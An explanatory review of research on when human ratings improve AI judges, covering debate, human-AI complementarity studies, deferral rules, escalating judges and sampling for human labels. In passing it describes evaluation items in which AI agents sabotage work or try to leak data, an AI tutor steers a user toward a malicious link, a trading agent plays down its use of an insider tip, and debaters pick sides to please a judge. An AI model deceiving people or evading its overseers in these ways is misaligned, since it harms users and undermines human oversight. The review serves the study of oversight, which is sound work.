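Debate raised both groups' scores by about 7 points. The 15.2-point figure in the study's abstract is the gap between mainstream judges' final scores in debate and consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy lowering their scores. Among sceptics, debate's final lead of 4.7 points over consultancy could be due to chance.

A single persuasive consultant was especially harmful when it argued against a judge who was right, and only 49.3% of those judges kept their correct answer. A second debater gives the judge a reason to doubt a misleading argument. The AI debaters also had relevant sources to cite, so the judges gained evidence as well as objections. Neither benefit would settle a dispute between people who accept the same evidence but weigh it differently.

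### Questions on which people would still differ

When both answers are defensible, researchers can't measure whether a debate makes the judge more accurate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues looked at the debaters' behaviour instead. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion on which each of four models consistently took a side. They then described to each model a judge who would probably hold the opposite view, and asked it to choose a side to defend.

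The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, which is a sensible way to win, but a judge may then hear only a better version of an opinion they already held. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured, even though another AI judge rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. An AI system decided who won these debates, so the results don't show how people would have judged them.

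Irving and Askell (2019) warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate could act as an amplifier, correcting the biases of a good judge but strengthening those of a poor one. Nobody knew which effect would dominate, so they called for experiments with people playing all the roles, including on questions about values.

They want a judge to give the answer that person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and an awareness of their own biases. Even then, they expect people and cultures to disagree about which actions are good. They advise that an AI system should recognise when a question depends on such a disagreement, and either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

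They argue that waiting is usually safe, though a driver whose brakes have failed must still swerve left or right. Someone grading outputs for training rarely has to decide so quickly and can leave an ambiguous item unscored. But if developers leave out every ambiguous item, the model gets no guidance on how to handle questions that divide people.

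## Where human raters correct AI judges

A human rating improves an AI judge's grade only if the person is right where the judge is wrong and the developer can tell when to use the human answer. The allocation hypothesis predicts that human ratings will improve grades the most on ambiguous items. Three linked studies counted how often people were right when AI was wrong.

### Corrections in both directions

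Suppose a person and an AI judge grade the same 100 answers, and a reliable key shows who was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The AI judge is right on 80 answers and the person on 70. The person corrects the AI judge on the 10 answers that only the person got right, and the AI judge would correct the person on another 20. An ideal router, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would score 90, which is 10 more than the AI judge alone.

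Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of human corrections the opportunity and the share of AI corrections the risk:

Opportunity = P(person right, AI wrong)

Risk = P(person wrong, AI right)

Ideal gain over the better of the two = the smaller of opportunity and risk

The gain from combining two judges depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as well as on their accuracy. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time gain nothing from each other if they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, each can correct the other on 16% of all items. If their mistakes never overlap, that rises to 20%.

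However, a high share of corrections doesn't prove that people know something the AI judge doesn't. On a yes-or-no task where the AI judge is right 65% of the time, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the judge's errors. These corrections would make up 17.5% of all items, and an ideal router would score 82.5%, although the coin carries no information about the answers. The ideal router can use lucky guesses because it has the answer key. The proper test is whether a router without the key can score higher than the better judge alone.

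### Fact checks

People passed that test in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini models had written to users. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating. In the first round, 475 crowd workers also checked the sentences, giving each an average of 5.5 ratings.

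| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI judge | 87.7% |
| AI judge, with the human majority where its confidence was 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |
| The same combination, with people who had seen the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI judge had low confidence on 280 sentences. People found these harder than the rest, but the AI judge's accuracy dropped much further, to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The human majority therefore got about 30 more sentences right, or 1.6 points on the whole set. Jain and colleagues picked the confidence cut-off of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

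They also tested nine ways for AI to assist the raters, with a separate group of people for each. Only showing the AI judge's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. When the AI judge was right, raters who saw this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, so the evidence did not lower accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI judge was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing AI arguments for both verdicts, a simple form of debate, did not improve accuracy.

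In a larger round with evidence, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which produced the combined score of 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, and raters improved with practice. By a later round, an unaided person scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combination without assistance reached 90.3%. Practice might explain about half of the two points that evidence seemed to add. Evidence no longer helped these experienced raters significantly, and showing them the AI judge's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

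The experiment does not show whether people did best on ambiguous sentences. Raters could mark a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", which would suit a claim with missing or conflicting evidence. But the researchers counted both ratings as "inaccurate", so the results do not separate these sentences from plainly false ones.

### A wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for the same benefit on 1,886 items from nine sources. These included graduate science questions, searches for facts, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and at least three crowd workers answered each one. The researchers left one source out of the main analysis because the model got 98.3% of it right, and used 952 of the remaining items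 to test their routers.

GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. People corrected the model on 8.9% of items, so a router that always chose correctly between them could have added almost nine points. The best real router added 0.4 points, or about four items out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

Low confidence was less useful here than in the fact-checking experiment, and it gave a router almost no basis for assigning items. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the human majority scored 35.2% and the model 37.7%. Many of these items were therefore hard for both. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

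Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence items. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose on average from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

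The other kind was a form of decomposition. GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, asked a person to answer the rest, and combined the answers. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Items | People unaided | People with subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for facts | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
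| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate science questions | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

The groups are tiny, and the 18% on very hard academic questions represents two correct answers. But the reasons for success and failure are still informative. A question that links several facts can be split into separate searches, which people can do one at a time. On the long stories, GPT-5-mini passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so the improvement came almost entirely from the model.

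On the graduate science questions, the model sometimes answered every subtask confidently and still reached the wrong conclusion. On the deception transcripts, it failed because its subtasks didn't address the original question. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

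### Safety tasks

The largest of the three studies focused on tasks that matter for supervising AI. Shi and colleagues collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets, with three people rating each item in each condition. They compared the most common human answer to each item with the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

People scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A router that always picked the correct judge when they disagreed would therefore have scored 78.0%. The researchers looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% and rejected several on which AI was already almost perfect, so these shares do not estimate how often people would correct an AI judge in ordinary work.

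Pairing Sonnet with people was more useful than pairing it with another AI model. On the 3,163 held-out test items, an ideal router would reach 74.9% accuracy with Sonnet and Gemini, but 78% to 79% with people and either model. People were slightly less accurate than both models, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes. People may have noticed different things. The lower overlap could also partly reflect random human errors, which overlap less with a model's errors than another model's systematic errors would.

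Real routers captured very little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Some routers did help, including one that raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0% on the test items and from 81.2% to 86.2% on fact searches.

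Confident AI mistakes were a major reason that routers missed human corrections. One router chose the human or AI answer based on which source was more consistent, and kept the AI answer in a tie. On unsafe instructions to household robots, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, so this router missed 39 human corrections. Another router, trained on Gemini's results, chose the AI answer every time and missed all 418 corrections.

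People corrected AI errors less often when they had AI assistance. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini had partly answered. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. Assistance improved accuracy only where the AI model was already right, so people's ratings matched the model's answers more closely.

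These comparisons do not prove that assistance caused the drop, because the researchers collected the data for each condition separately and have no record of assigning people at random. Still, people in the two earlier studies also tended to accept wrong AI verdicts or suggestions. A developer who wants people to catch an AI judge's mistakes should be wary of showing them its answer first.

### Which items people corrected

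If human ratings help most on ambiguous items, corrections should be most common where the standard is contested or the evidence is incomplete. The scores on Shi and colleagues' test items allow a rough check, with people working unaided and Sonnet as the AI judge:

| Dataset and question | People | Sonnet | Human corrections | AI corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune: which of two replies did another person prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
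| SHADE-Arena: did an AI agent behave suspiciously? | about 61% | 68.9% | 16.0% | about 24% |
| Liar's Bench: is an AI model's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| BBEH-Safety: logic puzzles, sarcasm, cartoon captions | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| CulturalBench: which statements about a culture are true? | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| FACTS: searches for facts | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
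| SafeAgent: should a household robot obey? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Diff-Aware: do law or medicine treat groups differently? | 37.9% | 84.5% | 6.9% | 53.5% |

Attune, the dataset most clearly about taste, has the highest share of human corrections. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because Sonnet corrected people even more often and both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If both guessed at random, each would correct the other on 25% of items. People made more corrections than Sonnet when the two replies were nearly identical (42 to 25), but Sonnet made more on the other pairs (75 to 28).

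Some Attune items were also missing information. In one item, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and one of the replies ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The original participant and three unaided raters preferred that reply. Sonnet's reasoning criticized the mention of a film as unprompted, and three raters who saw this reasoning chose the other reply. But neither Sonnet nor the raters had access to the earlier conversation, which may have made the film relevant.

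SHADE-Arena is a close second, and its long transcripts of AI agents at work are mostly complex. Xu and colleagues, using some of the same material, found that people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while AI was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine work, such as payments of the wrong amount. But a correction may also come from a faulty label. Shi and colleagues found that the agent really had tried to leak data in one transcript labeled innocent in the answer key. The label seemed to record whether the sabotage had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously.

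People had a clear overall advantage only on SafeAgent. On short, explicit instructions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. People were more cautious, which raises accuracy when a dataset contains many unsafe tasks. The answer key is also debatable in places. For example, it required the robot to refuse an instruction to slice a potato without guidance.

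Different standards may also explain many corrections on Liar's Bench. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports by AI trading agents that people accepted, while people made the opposite mistake twice. In one report, an agent that had traded after an insider tip wrote that it had considered the tip but not "acted directly" on it. The answer key labels the report honest because it mentions the tip, but a reader could reasonably object that the report plays down the tip's influence.

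People may have corrected Sonnet on CulturalBench because they expected each question to have one right answer, in which case the corrections have little to do with culture. Raters marked four statements true or false, and exactly one was true in 1,141 of 1,227 cases. When Sonnet had marked more than one statement true, people corrected it 96 times and it corrected them 23 times. When it had marked exactly one, people corrected it 20 times and it corrected them 133 times.

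Human corrections therefore are not clearly concentrated on either ambiguous or complex items. Some corrected items are neither. Xu and colleagues found that all 12 human corrections in one set of fact searches involved a single lookup, such as finding an actress's oldest film as a producer. Nobody has classified each item in these studies by ambiguity and complexity, and most of the datasets mix the two.

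### Experiments on complexity and uncertainty

Researchers can separate the effects of complexity and uncertainty by varying them independently. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) did this in *When in Doubt! Understanding the Role of Task Characteristics on Peer Decision-Making*, a travel-planning study at Delft University of Technology. They put 256 people into pairs and asked each pair to choose the most efficient of ten routes in three separate tasks. Some pairs had to consider four constraints, such as travel time and fare, and others eight. Within each group, half the pairs had exact information and half had ranges or probabilities for factors such as traffic and weather.

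Each person chose a route alone and then discussed it with a partner. An AI system recommended a route, and the pair made a final decision. The researchers set the system to be right in two of the three tasks.

| Condition | Pairs' final accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four constraints | 79% | 56% |
| Eight constraints | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 91% | 65% |
| Uncertain information | 51% | 43% |

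Uncertainty lowered accuracy by 40 points, and complexity lowered it by 17. With uncertain information, the pairs would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI system, whose advice was right 67% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that people should take over when information is unreliable.

The researchers fixed the system's accuracy in advance, so the experiment cannot show how a real AI system would handle uncertainty. Adding four constraints may also not be as large a change as replacing exact figures with ranges. If the ranges left more than one route defensible, some of the pairs' "errors" may have been reasonable choices. The experiment also tested planning rather than grading.

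Earlier studies that Salimzadeh and Gadiraju review found that people rely more on AI when a task needs specialised knowledge or extensive analysis. In a study of predicting reoffending, groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did, without necessarily making better decisions. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju therefore expected that uncertainty might make people rely on the AI system more. Instead, the pairs agreed with the system less, and the drop was significant only for uncertainty. Lower agreement does not necessarily mean that the pairs distrusted the system, because a pair that has settled on a wrong route will disagree with correct advice.

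The advice and discussion helped most on complex tasks. On tasks with eight constraints, accuracy rose by 7 points from the first individual choices to the final decision, compared with 3 points on tasks with four. The difference between certain and uncertain tasks was smaller and could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that AI assistance can reduce the burden of processing information, but they give less reason to expect it to help when the information itself is poor.

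An experiment with loan officers tested information load on real decisions. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, Lu and Zhang worked with a small-loan company in China whose officers saw either 12 or 70 pieces of information about an applicant. The longer list included shopping habits, phone use and visits to places such as shopping centres and hospitals. Before the company introduced AI, 12.8% of loans ended in default. With 70 pieces of information, the default rates were:

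- 10.6% when officers decided alone
- 5.2% when AI decided alone
- 3.1% when officers decided with AI advice and an explanation of it

AI made far better use of the long list than people did, as the allocation hypothesis predicts. But officers working with AI did better still, so people added something even when there was a lot of information to process. A lender can also reduce defaults by approving fewer people, so the default rates are incomplete evidence without the number of approvals. And a loan decision is partly ambiguous as well as complex, since nobody can be sure from even 70 facts whether someone will repay.

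The officers also reduced a bias in the AI system's decisions. The system treated online gaming as a strong sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. When officers saw the explanation and reconsidered, the gap between men and women tended to shrink. The default rate can show whether gaming predicts repayment, but not whether it is fair to use it. Someone has to judge that, and reasonable people may disagree.

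### Items without an answer key

The three studies of corrections are poorly suited to testing the hypothesis on ambiguous items because they need an answer key. Jain and colleagues used fact checks with agreed labels, and Xu and colleagues chose tasks with verifiable answers. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct, as supported by experts or a curated key. These rules make sense for measuring accuracy, but they remove most ambiguous items. Those that remain are mainly items where the dataset treats one person's preference as the correct answer, as Attune does, or where a label is questionable.

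Even a good answer key can distort the correction rate. If up to 10% of labels may be wrong, a correction rate of 12.7% could include a fair number of items where the AI judge was right and people matched a mistaken label. Wrong labels could also hide real corrections, so the size of the error is unknown.

On a truly ambiguous item, a person who disagrees with an AI judge may not be correcting it. Using the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues proposed, a developer could count a disagreement as a correction only when competent raters accept the person's answer and almost none accept the AI judge's. None of the three studies measured corrections this way.

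### Catching errors and finding out what people value

Without an answer key, a human rating can still reveal an error that the AI judge made, or it can be evidence of what a population values. These two uses call for different raters.

Raters can catch an AI judge's errors only if they are right where it is wrong. They need the relevant knowledge, enough time and suitable tools, and they should form a view before they see its verdict. They don't have to resemble the people who will use the product. One structural engineer is more useful for checking a bridge calculation than a hundred representative members of the public. A developer can test raters on items with known answers and keep the most accurate ones.

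To find out what a population values, the developer needs raters who represent that population. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are over 60, and that 70% of the older users and 30% of the younger ones would object to a joke. Then half of all users would object. If only 10% of the raters are over 60, about 34% of the raters will object (0.1 × 70% plus 0.9 × 30%). Hiring more raters in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be close to 34% instead of 50%.

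These raters should give their own opinions rather than guess what most people think, and the developer should keep the minority's answers. Raters still need to understand what they are rating. If someone likes a medical answer because it is reassuring, but hasn't noticed that it gives a dangerous dose, their rating doesn't show that they value dangerous advice. The developer may need experts to find factual errors before asking the public about tone or priorities.

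Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on some data, including human preferences. This is true of a person reporting their own preference, or of a whole population taken together, but an individual rater may still misjudge what someone else wants. On Attune, people matched the original participant's preference less often than Sonnet did, although the missing conversation may have made both less accurate.

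If the aim is to learn what people value, human ratings probably add the most on items that divide people, because a vote on a settled question shows only what people believe about it. This does not show that people would grade ambiguous items more accurately than an AI judge, and an AI judge might learn to predict a population's answers well. But Jain and colleagues point out that values change and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them, so developers would still need new human ratings to train the judge and check its predictions.

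## Rules for deciding which items go to people

A developer who can't afford a human rating for every item needs a rule for choosing which items to send to people. Computer scientists study this problem under the names learning to defer and algorithmic triage. The basic rule is to send an item to a person when

expected human loss + cost of the human rating < expected AI loss.

The loss is a number for how bad a mistake is, and the expected loss is that number multiplied by the chance of the mistake. Suppose that a wrong grade costs the developer $10, a human rating costs $1.50, and on one item the AI judge has a 30% chance of being wrong and a person has a 10% chance. The AI judge's expected loss is $3. The person's is $1, or $2.50 with the fee, so the item should go to the person. If the AI judge had only a 20% chance of being wrong, its expected loss would be $2, and the developer should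 keep the AI grade even though the person is more accurate.

The rule needs a definition of a wrong grade, which an ambiguous item may not have. Take the joke that 60% of people accept and 40% reject. The developer could define the loss in at least three ways, and each gives a different chance of a "wrong" grade:

| A grade is wrong if it | AI judge accepts the joke | AI judge rejects the joke | One random person |
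|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the majority | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Differs from a randomly chosen user | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Is one that almost nobody would defend | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the AI judge rejects the joke, the first two definitions favour asking a person, if the rating is cheap enough, and the third favours keeping the AI grade. The developer also needs to know how opinion is split before filling in the first two rows. One person's answer is almost useless for measuring that split.

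### Automating the confident cases

Even when the loss function is clear, a person's accuracy depends on what the AI system tells them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) account for this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by measuring a single curve. They call it a sufficient statistic because the best policy depends on human behaviour only through that curve.

In this setting, an AI system gives the probability x that a statement is true. The probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. The curve V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. The AI system alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The developer should automate the decision where that probability exceeds V(x) and ask a person otherwise. For example, if people get 90% right after seeing a probability of 0.95, the AI system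 should decide alone. If they get 70% right after seeing 0.6, a person should decide.

In an online fact-checking experiment, participants did worse than the AI fact-checker, GPT-4o, when it was confident. Perfectly rational people would never do worse than the AI system, because they could always adopt its answer. The participants gave about the right weight to GPT-4o's probability but too much to their own information.

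Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested each policy on new statements. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best policy automated the cases where GPT-4o was confident and sent the rest to people, and it was significantly more accurate than full automation. Showing people GPT-4o's probability on the cases they received added almost nothing to accuracy.

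A better model removed most of this advantage. In an updated version from August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues combined the same curve with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy sent a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They ran no new human experiment. Instead, they assumed that people would do as well on the statements GPT-5.6 Sol was uncertain about as on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. If the remaining statements are harder for people too, people would contribute even less.

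Every statement in the experiment came from a database that labels it true or false, so the results provide evidence about settled items but not about what to do with ambiguous ones.

### Judges that escalate when unsure

A developer can also choose a target level of agreement with people and let the AI judge decide only the items on which it is likely to meet that target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built such a system for comparing two replies. It works in three steps:

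1. **Estimate confidence.** The system prompts the AI judge several times, usually five. Each prompt contains a few comparisons by a different human rater, so that each run imitates a different person. The system averages the probabilities from these "simulated annotators", and the probability of the winning reply is the judge's confidence.
2. **Set a threshold.** The researchers take about 500 comparisons that people have already made and find how confident the judge must be to meet the target.
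3. **Escalate.** A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, a stronger model tries. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the developer can send the comparison to a person.

The second step allows for luck in the sample. Suppose the developer will tolerate disagreement with people on 15% of comparisons. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge decides 200 of the 500 comparisons and disagrees with people on 20, or 10%. The true rate could be higher, but an exact calculation puts it below about 13% with 90% confidence, so this threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge decides 300 and disagrees on 42, or 14%. The upper limit is now about 17%, which is more than the developer will tolerate, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

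Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way meets the target with at least the chosen confidence. On data from Chatbot Arena, they set a target of 85% agreement with people and ran the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The system met the target in 91% of the splits and decided 63% of the comparisons on average. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people on about 78% of them.

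The guarantee applies to the average over all the comparisons the system decides, so the system could still do badly on a small group of ambiguous ones. The guarantee is also for agreement with a human label, which is usually the majority's choice. The Chatbot Arena data had only one human label per comparison, so there the system learned to match whichever user voted.

Simulated annotators may improve confidence estimates mostly by varying the prompts and averaging the results, rather than by imitating people. On one dataset, GPT-4's stated probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Simulated annotators reduced this gap to 9.5 points, and the gap still fell to 11 points when the researchers replaced the human preferences in the prompts with random ones.

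People disagreed more on the comparisons that the system declined to judge. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings for each comparison and found that an average of 81.5% of raters chose the majority's answer on the declined comparisons, against 90.2% on the others. If every comparison had three raters, these figures would mean that people split on 56% of the declined comparisons and 29% of the others. The similarity of the paired replies in length or wording did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the system wasn't simply avoiding pairs that looked alike.

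These figures show that low confidence is related to human disagreement, but it would be a poor way of sorting items, because nearly half of the declined comparisons would have had unanimous raters. Some of the disagreement may also come from difficulty. In the three studies of human corrections, routers based on confidence captured little of the possible gain on tasks other than fact-checking.

### Signs of ambiguity before anyone rates an item

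To treat ambiguous items differently, a developer has to find them, preferably without paying several people to rate each one. An obvious sign is a spread in the AI judge's scores. If the judge gives a reply a 40% probability of a 6 and a 40% probability of an 8, it might be reflecting two common opinions.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the spread of an AI judge's scores with the spread of human judgements, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as judges. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, the two were only weakly correlated, and there was no correlation when Llama simply picked the better reply. On 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

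The spread of a judge's scores is harder to use as a signal when the judge is asked to explain its score before giving it. When GPT-4o scored single replies from MT-Bench, writing a short explanation first reduced the standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.116 to 0.041. Once the model has written an argument for one score, it puts little probability on any other.

#### Two sources of uncertainty

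A model's uncertainty can come from its own ignorance or from the existence of several good answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show why its answers alone can't separate the two. They write the total uncertainty as

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

Here p\* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's. The first term on the right, the entropy of p\*, measures how varied the correct answers are. The second measures how far p is from p\*.

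One question in the dataset asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. The true distribution of answers is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that gives these answers in the same proportions looks uncertain but has an error of zero. If Elsa were the only correct answer, the same output would have an error of −ln 0.67, or 0.40. Nobody could tell from the output alone which case applied.

Tomov and colleagues then tested whether common uncertainty measures could rank questions by the model's true error. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. One leading measure, which checks how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between attempts, scored 0.73 to 0.91 across six models on trivia questions with single answers. On two sets of questions with several answers, it scored 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures ranked the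 errors backwards.

The size of this drop depends on a questionable definition of truth. The researchers estimated p\* from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, but more mentions don't make an answer more correct. The argument about the two sources of uncertainty doesn't depend on that choice. It implies that a router based on confidence will be least reliable on the items that, under the allocation hypothesis, should go to people.

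#### Detecting ambiguity directly

An uncertainty measure that fails to find errors on ambiguous items could still be good at finding the ambiguous items. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, using AmbigQA, a set of questions, many of which have several valid answers. One question asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

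Six uncertainty measures from Llama-3.1-8B ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one only 54% or 55% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did so 71% to 73% of the time, so the model seems to contain information about ambiguity that doesn't show in its answers. However, the classifiers reached only 49% and 60% on a small set of questions where the evidence conflicts, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. To use such a classifier, a developer would need access to the model's activations and a set of items labelled as ambiguous, and the classifier might recognise only one kind of ambiguity.

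Another approach is to ask a model what share of people would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training small models on thousands of human ratings. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, using the best of many prompted models and the better of two trained ones:

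| Dataset | Prompted large model | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotions in posts | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotions in posts | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotions in posts | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The last row is the closest to grading AI outputs, and its correlation of 0.23 is discouraging because it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a handful of raters gives only a rough measure of how divided people are. Disagreement about hate speech is easier to predict, perhaps because certain topics and words reliably divide people.

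Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers were worse at predicting how people would split when they were strongly divided. In a sample of cases where a reasoning model and an ordinary one differed, the reasoning model usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

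Disagreement between different models is a more promising signal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had thirteen language models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. Two randomly drawn models disagreed about 8% of the time when the students agreed, and about 25% of the time when the students split.

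They then used the models to choose texts before crowd workers had seen them. From each study, they picked the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The crowd workers were more divided on the second group, by 14 percentage points on the same measure. Developers need this kind of prediction, but a text can divide both models and people because it is difficult rather than ambiguous. The tasks also involved classifying short texts, not long AI outputs. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, since a weak model's errors would look like ambiguity.

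### Correcting many AI scores with a few human labels

A developer who only wants to know a model's average grade can do without a decision about every item. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average of many AI scores with a small random sample of human ones:

corrected average = average AI score on all items + average of (human score − AI score) on the sample.

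Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 replies an average score of 4.1 out of 5. People rate a random sample of 300 of these replies and score them 0.3 lower on average than the AI judge did. The corrected average is 3.8.

The precision of the correction depends on how much the difference between human and AI scores varies from item to item. If the AI judge scored every item exactly 0.3 too high, one human label would be enough to correct it. If the differences have a standard deviation of S, known as the residual spread, the corrected average has a variance of about S²/n with n human labels.

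#### Spreading the labels

The developer can do better by sorting the items into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose that 20% of items are ambiguous, with a residual spread of 1.2, and 80% are complex, with a residual spread of 0.4. If the developer buys n_a labels for the ambiguous items and n_c for the complex ones, the variance is

(0.2² × 1.2²) / n_a + (0.8² × 0.4²) / n_c.

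The variance is lowest when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of items times its residual spread. These products are 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 for the ambiguous items and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the complex ones. With 300 labels, the ambiguous items should get about 129 (300 × 0.24 / 0.56) and the complex items about 171.

| Ambiguous items | Complex items | Variance | Standard error |
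|---|---|---|---|
| 60 labels | 240 labels | 0.00139 | 0.037 |
| 129 labels | 171 labels | 0.00105 | 0.032 |
| 270 labels | 30 labels | 0.00363 | 0.060 |

The first row shows the labels divided in proportion to the number of items. The best split gives about a quarter less variance, and a developer using the proportional split would need about 398 labels to match that variance.

The example supports only a mild version of the allocation hypothesis. Each ambiguous item is more than three times as likely to get a human label as each complex item, but complex items still get most of the labels because there are so many of them. Giving 90% of the labels to ambiguous items makes the estimate much worse than ignoring the distinction between ambiguous and complex items. With these group sizes, ambiguous items would need a residual spread over 1.6, four times that of the complex items, to justify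 giving them more than half of the labels.

The best number of labels for a group is also inversely proportional to the square root of the price per label. If an expert's label for a complex item cost four times as much as a label for an ambiguous one, the developer should buy three labels for ambiguous items for every two for complex items. The complex items would still take up nearly three-quarters of the budget.

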